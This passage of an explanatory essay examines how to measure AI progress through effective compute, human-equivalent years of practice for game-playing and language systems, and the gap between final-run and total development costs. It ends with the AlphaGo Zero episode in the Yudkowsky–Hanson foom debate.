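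Greenblatt's estimate of 4.2 orders of magnitude does not confirm Davidson's estimate of 4, because the two cover different ranges. Greenblatt's range runs from the median professional to the best in the world. Davidson's runs from AI that can do a fifth of all work to ordinary professional standard, about where Greenblatt's begins. Neither covers the full distance from beginner to best. If the two estimates could be added, the total would be about 8 orders of magnitude.

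Greenblatt also thinks standard deviations make the last part of the range look too short. The alternative is to count ranks, with each tenfold increase in effective compute making an AI system's rank 20 times as good. Going from 63rd best in the profession to the best takes about 0.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute if progress is measured in standard deviations, and about 1.4 if it is measured in ranks. Greenblatt expects ranks to be more accurate near the top of the human range, partly because of how long AI has taken to cross that part in the past.

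Both forecasters expect growth to accelerate once AI can do the research. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute will grow by 6 orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company. At that rate, AI would cover 4.2 orders of magnitude in about eight months.

### Less compute, better model

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows why training compute alone is a poor guide to progress. Every earlier GPT model had used more training compute than the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

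Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how OpenAI divided its compute. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then improves its behaviour and its ability to solve problems. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to teach models to reason through problems during post-training, which made extra compute there much more productive.

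Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The better algorithms raise effective compute about tenfold, so a developer could halve its actual compute and still have more effective compute than before. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten comes from limited data and depends on which test is used.

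OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the data and the spare compute for experiments, and was short of time because rivals were ahead in coding. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, with GPT-6 using more than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match it in eight months at that pace, and after that it could grow no faster than the budget for the whole run.

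GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would have become 56 times as large in that time. The very largest runs produced models such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which did not clearly beat the best of its competitors. Putting the fivefold rate into the formula would therefore have meant using the growth of the largest models rather than the best ones.

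Even a single model's training compute can be hard to determine. A developer may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

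## Experience: how many human years of practice a system used

Human-equivalent experience is the time a person would need to play the games, or read the text, that a system learned from. For games, the formula is

years = number of games × hours per game / hours of play in a year

For text, the calculation uses words instead of games, and the hours it takes to read a word instead of hours per game. A person who played without stopping would play for 8,760 hours a year.

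### AlphaZero's games in human years

AlphaZero played 44 million games in its chess training run. At an hour per game, a person playing without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many (44,000,000 hours divided by 8,760 hours per year). The estimate changes considerably if the games are shorter or the person plays only for a normal working day.

| Time per game | Years without a break | Years at eight hours a day |
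|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5,000 | 15,100 |
| 15 minutes | 1,260 | 3,770 |

The largest of the four figures is 12 times the smallest, though all describe the same run. They cover the whole run, but AlphaZero passed Stockfish after about 19 million games, or 2,200 years at one hour per game. AlphaZero played both sides of every game, so counting each side as separate practice would double all these figures.

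Comparing the number of games avoids having to assume how long each game lasts. A grandmaster who played five games a day for 40 years, most of them quick games online, would play 73,000 games. AlphaZero played 600 times as many, at 1,360 games a second, so it matched the grandmaster's total every 54 seconds.

The number of games a system plays in training does not simply measure how much practice the game requires. AlphaZero trained for the same number of steps in chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues report that it played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go.

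### OpenAI Five's 180 years a day

In June 2018, OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five played 180 years of Dota 2 against itself every day. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) also gave 900 years a day, which counts each of a team's five players separately. The 180 years are therefore comparable to the time a human team spends practising together, and the 900 years to its members' combined practice time.

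The system that Berner and colleagues describe accumulated its large totals by playing many games at once, each at about half normal speed, although PCGamesInsider.biz reported that the program played at a "vastly accelerated rate". To fit 180 years of play into a day at half speed, OpenAI would have needed to run about 131,000 games at once. It had 128,000 processor cores, or roughly one per game. The 180-year figure is therefore plausible if the June version also ran at half speed.

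OpenAI put the program's total practice by April 2019 at about 45,000 years over ten months, an average of 250 years a day. That average is correct for the 180 days the program spent training, but over the full ten months, or about 300 days, it would be 150. Restarts and returns to earlier versions took up the other 120 or so days.

The training records provide another check on OpenAI's figure of 45,000 years. By 5 April 2019, OpenAI Five had completed about 220,000 training iterations of 32 updates each. Each update used between 1 and 3.1 million timesteps, and a timestep covers 0.133 seconds of play. Multiplying these gives between 29,000 and 94,000 years, depending on the average batch size. The program used some data more than once, which would lower the result, but OpenAI's figure is well within the range.

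The same calculation for Rerun, the second run from scratch, gives about 7,200 years in its first 42 days. By then it had a higher rating than the version that had beaten the world champions. Learning the game under fixed rules, with settings the team had already worked out, took about a sixth as much experience as the original run.

It is less clear what counts as one year of play. Rerun used 51,200 processor cores. If each core ran one game at half speed, together they would produce only 70 years of play a day, but the training data amounted to about 170 years a day. Either each core ran more than two games at a time, or the data included each game twice, once from each team's side.

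Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told PCGamesInsider.biz that people need up to 20,000 hours to reach professional level, and that the program played 100 lifetimes a day. At 180 years a day, it played 1.6 million hours daily, enough practice for 79 professionals at 20,000 hours each. The 45,000 years would be enough for about 20,000 professionals.

### AlphaStar's 200 years

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft II during 14 days of training. An agent would have to play about 5,200 games at once at normal speed to reach that total, which fits DeepMind's description of many thousands of parallel games.

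The 200 years are the maximum for one agent, but DeepMind trained a league of agents against each other. New agents branched off from existing ones, so they started with skills those agents had already acquired, and they learned from opponents that had also practised. The program that beat MaNa therefore drew on more than 200 years of experience.

DeepMind trained a later version for longer. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes 12 agents that trained for 44 days, each playing 16,000 matches at a time. If the matches ran at normal speed, each agent got about 1,900 years of play.

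The system's data-processing rate suggests a lower figure. Each agent's network learned from about 50,000 decisions a second and used each decision twice, so 25,000 were new. Agents made a decision about every 0.37 seconds of play, which gives about 1,100 years of play per agent, or 13,000 for all 12. At that rate, the matches would have run at about 0.6 times normal speed. This estimate is rough because the interval between decisions may have been different during training.

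### Why practice makes AI look slow

Human-equivalent experience and training hours are related by

experience = training time × games in progress × speed of each game

where speed is relative to a person's. The table applies this to three systems, with chess games of one hour.

| System | Training time | Games in progress | Speed of each game | Human years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 5,400 | 900 times | 5,000 |
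| OpenAI Five, June 2018 | 1 day | 131,000 | 0.5 times | 180 |
| Later AlphaStar, one agent | 44 days | 16,000 | 0.6 times | 1,100 |

Playing 1,000 games in parallel takes no longer than playing one, but it counts as 1,000 games of experience. AlphaZero reached Stockfish's level in 4 hours and accumulated 2,200 years of experience in that time, so its progress looks very fast by the first measure and very slow by the second.

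Developers can trade training time against human years of practice. In OpenAI's early Dota 2 experiments, a larger batch cut the training hours but used 3.2 times as much data, which increased the human years of practice.

Developers who can generate games easily also have little reason to use fewer of them. Berner and colleagues found that using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times could stop the program from learning to play competently. They aimed to use each piece of data about once. A developer with few games would have had to find a way to reuse them, as people do when they study a game they have lost.

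### What people know before they start

The years of practice start at a person's first game, but people already know a great deal by then. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) calls part of this knowledge "start-up software". By two months, babies expect objects to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other. Later, a child watching a new video game can guess that the character wants rewards and avoids harm. Whether children are born with such knowledge or learn it early doesn't affect the argument, because they have it before they pick up the game.

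By age ten, a child who is awake 14 hours a day has had about 50,000 hours of experience of the world, more than twice what Brockman allowed for becoming a professional at Dota 2. AlphaZero started with random parameters and the rules of the game. People can reasonably disagree about how much of a child's earlier experience should count as practice for chess, but a count of games leaves out all of it.

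People also learn from what others have found out, which can save them a great many games of practice. OpenAI Five discovered that it could be worthwhile to give up the safer part of its own territory in exchange for control of the opponent's. The Dota 2 commentator Blitz said that he learned this only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him.

Before AlphaStar's agents played each other, they learned to imitate players in 971,000 recorded human games. At about ten minutes a game, those recordings contain 18 years of play. After imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players.

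In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the human games mattered. An agent trained without them had an Elo rating of 149 after 10 billion decisions, or more than a century of play, while StarCraft II's built-in "very easy" opponent was rated 418. An agent that used the human games in every way DeepMind had devised reached 1,540. The 200 years reported for the first AlphaStar agents count only play after imitation, so they leave out the human games, which were an essential part of what the agents learned from.

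Programmers can also pass on knowledge through the reward. OpenAI Five received rewards for things that human players use to judge how they are doing, such as collecting resources. When OpenAI rewarded only wins and losses in an experiment on the one-against-one version of Dota 2, training was about ten times slower and ended at a lower skill level.

### Search, shared learning and the value of a game

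A year of self-play can involve very different amounts of search, depending on the system. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, or 80,000 in a game of 100 moves. A person who spent an hour on the same game would have 36 seconds per move and could consider only a small fraction as many continuations. OpenAI Five used no search, so a year of its practice contains only the play itself, while a year of AlphaZero's also includes positions it examined but did not play.

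Copies of a program can also pool what they learn. AlphaZero's games all trained the same network, while a person has to study other people's games to learn from them. The chess-playing public may be a fairer comparison than one grandmaster, since a million people playing 88 games each among themselves would also produce 44 million games.

Chess players have pooled their knowledge of openings for centuries. Silver and colleagues looked at the 12 most common human openings, each of which appeared more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all 12 during self-play and used them often. By that comparison, its millions of games reproduced what one person learns in a career and also part of what a large community had learned.

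Players can also learn much more from some games than from others. AlphaZero's first games were close to random, and few people would learn much from thousands of years of random chess. Even a good game provides only a little information about who was ahead because, as Wu points out, the program gets a single result, win or loss, and luck affects it.

The choice of opponents matters too. In AlphaStar's league, an agent's games against opponents it nearly always beat were mostly wasted, so Vinyals and colleagues chose harder opponents more often. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* applies the same idea to positions. About half of its program's games started from saved positions that still had promising moves to explore. Training then favoured positions where the search result differed most from the network's own prediction. At first the program kept only the latest 600,000 positions,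 so that better play quickly replaced its weakest early games. By the end it kept up to 20 million.

### Atari games, from 924 hours to two

A system's sample efficiency is how much skill it gains from a given amount of experience. Atari video games are a convenient test because people and programs can play the same game for a known time. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN, a neural network that learned from the screen image and the score, matched or beat a professional games tester on 29 of 49 games.

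Lake and colleagues compared how much the human tester and DQN had practiced. The tester had about two hours on each game, although they had probably played some of the games before. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, which is about 924 hours at 60 frames a second, or nearly 500 times as much. It also replayed each frame about eight more times during training.

The difference was especially large in Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After its 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10% of what the tester did. Later versions reached 83% and then 96%. One of them was below 3.5% after two hours, close to the 1.5% that random play achieves. It reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231.

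Two members of Lake's team tried the game after watching a two-minute video of expert play. One scored 7,810 points after about 15 minutes of practice, and the other scored 6,710 after no more than 20. The tester's average was 4,335. These were informal trials with one score per person, but Pouncy, Xu and colleagues also report that people can learn to play Atari games well in minutes, while the best programs needed hundreds of hours.

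Lake and colleagues took the gap as evidence that people learn differently. They pointed out that someone who understands Frostbite can immediately pursue a new goal, such as getting the lowest score or losing as quickly as possible, while DQN would have needed retraining.

In the six years to 2021, the playing time a program needed for human-level scores on a typical game in such tests fell from hundreds of hours to about what the human tester had. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to search ahead. After two hours of play on each of 26 games, it averaged about 190% of the human reference score. A few very high scores raised that average, but the median was also above the human level.

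EfficientZero's two hours of play, like AlphaZero's years, don't count search, where it did much of its practice, or the many training examples it drew from each moment of play. Its developers reduced the amount of play by doing more computation for each hour of it, which makes sense when experience is scarce but not when games are easy to generate.

### Fewer games of Go and chess

The number of self-play games has also fallen since AlphaZero. In Go, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after 4.2 million games, compared with ELF OpenGo's roughly 20 million. At an hour per game, that is 480 years instead of 2,300. KataGo used about 50 times less compute but only about five times fewer games, so most of the compute saving came from using less compute per game.

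In chess, Braun's program played 3.25 million games, about 7% of AlphaZero's total. At an hour each, they would take 370 years of nonstop play. Many of the games started partway through, however, and nobody has established whether the program is as strong as AlphaZero.

Both programs are far less sample-efficient than humans in these games. A grandmaster who plays 73,000 games in a career would need 45 careers to match Braun's total and 58 to match KataGo's.

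### Words read by a model and heard by a child

For language models, the equivalent calculation uses words. The large model in Min's example trains on 10 trillion tokens, or 7.5 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. Someone who read 250 words a minute without a break would read about 131 million words a year and need 57,000 years to finish.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that children need fewer than 100 million words to learn a language, 75,000 times fewer than in Min's example. The competition asked researchers to train models on 100 million words or fewer. The winning models did better on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words, but people still did better on many language tests.

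This comparison also favours the child in some ways and the model in others. A child sees and touches the things people are talking about, and gets answers to questions. A large language model learns facts, programming languages and dozens of human languages that no child picks up from 100 million words, so much of its training text goes towards things other than learning to speak.

Repetition also makes the count ambiguous. The winning BabyLM models went through their text many times, and the competition's 2025 rules limited models to ten passes, so a model with 100 million words of text could process a billion. Min's 2026 experiments suggest that large models could benefit from many more passes, about 214 in the example with 10 trillion tokens. That model's experience would be 57,000 years of reading if we count the text only once, or about 12 million years if we count every pass.

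## Cost: the final training run and everything before it

Most published figures for training time, compute or practice cover only the run that produced the finished system. Developers usually spend heavily before that on experiments, smaller versions and failed runs. The $43.20 chess run, for example, was the last of five campaigns. An estimate of a system's cost therefore depends on how much of the earlier work it includes.

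| Total | What it includes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | Compute for the run that produced the finished system | What would the same run cost again? |
| Development compute | The final run plus experiments, failed runs and discarded versions | How much computation did it take to find out what works? |
| Full development cost | Development compute plus staff and data | How much money did the developer need? |
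| Copying cost | Whatever a later developer spends to match a known result | How much do others need to catch up? |

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the hardware and energy for the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $40 million. They put hardware for its whole development, including experiments, at $90 million. Across the four models they studied in detail, hardware made up 47 to 64% of the full development cost and staff 29 to 49%. A hardware share in that range implies that GPT-4 cost about $140 million to $190 million to develop, excluding the purchase of training data.

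The chips for the final run cost far more to buy, about $800 million. Cottier and colleagues charge a run only for the value the chips lose while it uses them. Chips lose about 28% of their value in a year, so OpenAI's suppliers still had usable hardware worth most of the $800 million when the run ended. The $40 million measures what the run used up, so the purchase price is the better guide to who could afford to attempt one.

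### OpenAI Five and its mid-run changes

OpenAI Five began its main run on 30 June 2018 and beat the world champions on 13 April 2019, after 180 days of actual training. By the time OpenAI switched it off nine days later, its training compute had risen from 770 to 820 petaflop/s-days.

During the run, Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions of Dota 2. OpenAI gradually let the program use more items and actions, and also gave it more information about the state of play. In August 2018 the team doubled the size of the network's memory layer, which increased the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million.

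Restarting training after each change would have cost too much, so Berner and colleagues adapted the trained network to the change and continued, a process they call surgery. They did this more than twenty times, about once every two weeks, and many other attempts failed.

To give the program a new piece of information, the team had to fit it into the network without disturbing what the program had already learned. The condition is

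π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every game state s

E converts a game state into the numbers that the network receives, and π converts those numbers into an action. The hats mark the versions after surgery. The new network must therefore play exactly as the old one did, even though it receives new information. Berner and colleagues achieved this by setting the connections from the new inputs to zero. Those inputs had no effect at first, and training then strengthened any connections that proved useful.

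Other changes allowed only an approximate match. The team gave the new connections in the larger memory layer small random values, because the added units would all have stayed identical if every new connection had started at zero. The team introduced new actions gradually, starting with a small share of the training games. It once gave the program control of an action called buyback all at once. Buyback lets a player pay to bring a dead character back immediately. The program used it badly, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides used it badly.

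### Rerun, at a fifth of the compute

OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch after the match, using the final versions of the game, network and code throughout, so it needed no surgery.

Berner and colleagues give two end dates for Rerun. In one passage they say it ran from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is 25 days, but also that it took two months. In their appendix the end date is 12 July, and their schedule of training settings includes a change on day 42. The July date fits both the two-month length and the day 42 change, so Rerun took 55 days.

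| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten months, with 180 days of training | 55 days |
| Compute in petaflop/s-days | 770 by the championship match | 150 |
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

OpenAI could not have saved the difference by starting with Rerun. Berner and colleagues explain that the first run taught them the lessons behind the final code and game environment, "without which it would not be possible to train Rerun". They had too little compute to test changes to the training settings in separate experiments, so they tried them on the main run, keeping some and reversing others. During Rerun they changed only four settings, on a schedule based on what they had learned.

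Updates to the game would have been another obstacle. OpenAI Five moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before it played the champions. A 55-day run that began when that version arrived would have finished at the end of May, about a month and a half after the match.

Berner and colleagues also estimate that replacing surgery with twenty fresh runs of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of ten. At 150 petaflop/s-days per run, this would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times as much compute as OpenAI Five used. The team concedes that it would probably have made fewer changes if each one had meant starting again. Surgery also limited OpenAI Five's skill, which levelled off below Rerun's.

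Surgery makes it hard to say what counts as the final run. Suppose a team spends 300 petaflop/s-days training on an old version of a game and another 300 on a new one. If it restarts from scratch for the new version, researchers would normally report a final run of 300. If it uses surgery, they would report 600, although the total computation is the same in both cases.

OpenAI Five's figure of 770 petaflop/s-days therefore includes a lot of experimentation that other final-run figures leave out, but it omits small studies, false starts and everything before 30 June 2018, including the version that played amateur teams earlier that month. If Rerun is counted as the final run instead, the final run accounts for 15% of the 970 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI Five and Rerun used together.

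### The final run's share at AI companies

The share is similar at companies that build language models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI's figure is for 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on R&D compute. Over roughly the following year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million.

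The accounts give total spending but not the price of each final run. Denain and Wu estimated that from the number of operations:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed per chip × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

with peak speed in operations per hour. For most training they assumed that chips did useful work at 15 to 35% of their peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Because companies pay for a model before they release it, the analysis matched each period of spending with models released up to a quarter later.

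OpenAI's total is less certain, because it comes from press reports about documents for investors. According to these reports, training compute cost $3 billion and research compute cost $1 billion, but the $1 billion is only one year's share of a research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion in 2024 and the total to $5 billion. For GPT-4.5's final run, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost $130 million with all three inputs at their lowest and $1.2 billion with all three at their highest, although they are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

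MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. This figure is probably too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them.

These are final runs' shares of spending. Their shares of computation are probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often while people fix errors or wait for the next job. For example, if final runs account for 10% of spending and run at 30% utilisation, while everything else runs at 15%, final runs do 18% of the operations.

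The 2024 split may also be out of date for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is roughly seven times its 2024 total, which included the compute that served its users.

Including staff costs makes the final run's share smaller still. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts, in 2025 MiniMax spent about a third as much on staff as on R&D compute, and Z.ai about two-fifths. Adding those amounts to the totals would reduce the final runs' share from 22.6% to about 17% at MiniMax and from 12.3% to about 9% at Z.ai. The periods do not match exactly, and some of the staff worked on other things.

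### Moshi and Olmo 3, from the training logs

Two research projects kept records detailed enough to measure the final runs' share of compute directly. One was Moshi, a model that listens and talks in real time, which the French laboratory Kyutai built over nine months. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 3,534 training runs and the totals for Moshi's underlying language model. The whole project used 372 GPU-years, and the final runs accounted for less than 4% of that.

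| Part of Moshi | Phase | Final run's share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer, which turns sound into tokens and back | Training | 0.9% |
| Main model | Pre-training | 3.9% |
| Main model | Post-training | 0.9% |
| Main model | Fine-tuning on specialised data | 2.0% |
| Generator of artificial conversations for training | Post-training | 10.6% |
| Generator of artificial conversations for training | Fine-tuning on specialised data | 8.2% |
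| Language model | Training | 15.5% |

López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how new each kind of model was. Other laboratories had been building language models for years, so Kyutai could use established methods, and the total for its language model was about 6.5 times the final run. Few people had built anything like the main model, whose total was about 40 times its final run. The conversation generator was a variant of the main model, so Kyutai had already solved many of the problems involved in building it.

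Outside the language model, 71% of the compute for Moshi went to designing the system and choosing its settings. Failed runs took 10% and debugging 4%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and ablations, which change one feature at a time to measure its effect. Kyutai did most of this last work after training the final model, so most of the 11% doesn't count toward the compute needed to reach Moshi's abilities, though it does count toward the project's total.

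Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million GPU-hours spent developing the models, of which final runs took 1.49 million, or 18%. Final runs took 31.5% of the GPU-hours in pre-training but less than 9% in every stage of post-training. Each stage has its own choices of data and settings, and developers try many combinations before a final run that may be quite short.

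The Olmo 3 count leaves out 4.9 million GPU-hours that the team used to generate training text. Those hours were on slower chips, so they can't be added directly to the total, but the team estimated emissions for all the work on the same basis. Final runs account for 19% of emissions without the text generation and 16% with it.

These shares are lower than researchers had expected. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2, which puts the final run's share between 25% and 83%. They based this on models such as GPT-3, whose smaller versions alone added 14% to the main run, and OPT-175B, whose developers put the total at about twice the largest run. Developing Olmo 3 took 5.6 times the compute of its final run.

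Post-training explains part of the increase. Morrison and colleagues found a share of about 50% for earlier models, in a study that concentrated on pre-training. The company figures are also broader than Cottier and colleagues' estimate, because a year of R&D spending includes research for future models and work on models the company never releases.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

The best-known dispute over these totals concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that released its V3 language model in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report put V3's full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. The company had 2,048 of the chips, so that much training would take about 57 days.

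The $2 is a hypothetical rental price, as heise online's *DeepSeek* explains. According to the technical report, the total covers only the official training, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". The total is therefore an estimate of what the final run would cost someone who rented the chips.

Many people read the $5.6 million as the price of developing the model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts it at a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, which would make those models cost about $280 million each. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* objected that the figures in circulation were "not yet true". According to a later note on the article, this mostly referred to the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had stated what the figure left out.

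The reported 2.8 million chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million from V3's size and the amount of training text. It predicts a cost of only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes cheaper computation.

A second check uses a common rule, under which training takes about six operations per parameter per token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

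6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

To do that in 2.788 million hours, each chip would have to run at 22 to 33% of its peak speed, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Both figures are within the range Denain and Wu assume for such chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the final run of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model people most often compared with V3, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 to 15 times as much as V3's. DeepSeek trained a competitive model with much less compute, but the reduction was well below fiftyfold. GPT-4o was also seven months older, so some of the reduction probably came from general progress in algorithms.

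Outside estimates of DeepSeek's spending were then much higher. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, compared using the headline $5.6 million to taking one item on a parts list for the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800. They put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to run them. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for financial trading, serving users and research, so the $1.6 billion is not the cost of V3 either.

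Patel and colleagues give a more useful estimate of one missing cost, the development of multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory V3 needs while it writes. They report that the method took a team several months to develop, with many GPU-hours of experiments. DeepSeek had already used it in its previous model, V2, so there is no single correct way to divide the cost between the two.

The shares from other companies give a rough idea of V3's development compute. The total was about $25 million if the final run made up 22.6% of it, as at MiniMax, or about $58 million if the share was 9.6%, as at OpenAI. Both totals exclude staff and the extra training for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. DeepSeek did not report the compute for that training at the time.

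### Pioneers, followers and dates

A forecaster who mixes up these totals can predict a new ability for the wrong year. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest final runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Suppose budgets for development compute grow at that rate, and some ability takes $100 million to develop, including a final run of $10 million. A forecaster who knows only the $10 million figure will expect the ability when budgets reach $10 million, 2.6 years too early. With the final-run shares that Denain and Wu found, the error would be 1.7 to 2.7 years.

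Comparing final runs can also make compute requirements appear to fall faster than they do. Three months after OpenAI Five beat the champions, Rerun surpassed it with a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed to play at this level would fall by nearly three orders of magnitude a year, whereas Davidson estimates that better algorithms reduce compute requirements by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. OpenAI made this one-time saving by skipping detours on which it had already spent compute.

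A rival would have saved even more, because it would have skipped the detours. According to Denain and Wu, followers can learn from leaders by reading publications, hearing rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves, or training on text that it produces. Anthropic, for instance, accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for such training. Followers also know that the result is possible, so they can concentrate on reaching it.

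If followers need fewer experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their compute. OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, fits this prediction, since its final run cost about $2 million, roughly half the total. MiniMax's share of 22.6% also fits, but Z.ai's 12.3% is only slightly above OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question, especially when the estimates are so uncertain.

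Part of a follower's savings comes from general progress in algorithms. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by three quarters each year. A developer who starts a year later benefits from this even without studying the pioneer's model, and the pioneer also benefits when it trains its next model.

A follower still has to pay for more than the final training run. Its engineers have to get the method working on their own chips and data, and published descriptions often leave out important details. MiniMax and Z.ai could both learn from the leading companies, yet more than three-quarters of their R&D compute spending went to work other than the final training runs of released models.

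## Reading hours of training as the speed of AI progress

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, much of the excitement was about its three days of training. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program had accumulated "thousands of years of human knowledge" in a few days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, soon used the result in a long-running argument about how suddenly AI would surpass people.

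His opponent was the economist Robin Hanson. Since 2008 they had debated "foom", in which one AI system rapidly improves itself until it is far ahead of everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". That definition is about calendar time, so it can't be compared directly with the three days of training time.

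### The argument from AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* compared the program with Hanson's position. As Yudkowsky understood it, Hanson expected AI to depend on knowledge built up in each field and on specialised components from many companies, so no single laboratory could get far ahead. Hanson expected architecture, the basic design of a system, to matter much less.

AlphaGo Zero did not fit that picture well. It used no human games, yet it became stronger than the versions of AlphaGo that had learned from them. A single laboratory built it, using one neural network instead of two and no hand-made descriptions of the position. Yudkowsky also stressed that in only two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far above any human, without any AI needing to improve itself.

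He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play. "It still took humans centuries to learn how to play it," he wrote, and he equated those centuries with 3 days of AI learning.

The claims about design are well supported and don't depend on any measure of time. Architecture mattered a great deal in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared four networks trained on the same fixed collection of games, so that only the design differed. Switching from the older type of network to a residual network, which has shortcuts between its layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one added around another 600.

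### How many chips trained AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's post begins "AlphaGo Zero uses 4 TPUs" and gives the 3 days of self-play in the same sentence. The finished program played its matches on a machine with 4 TPUs, but a reader could easily conclude from the sentence that four chips learned Go in three days.

Silver and colleagues don't say how many chips played the training games, but their other figures allow an estimate. The program played 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasted 200 moves, one machine would have needed

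4,900,000 × 200 × 0.4 seconds = 392 million seconds

or about 12.4 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed about 1,500 machines.

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) made the same calculation with 211 moves a game and got 1,595 machines. It assumed each had 4 TPUs, like the match machine, which gives 6,380 chips and a rental cost of about $3 million. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) assumed 250 moves a game and one TPU per game, and got about 2,000 TPUs. According to the essay, Aja Huang of DeepMind confirmed that number.

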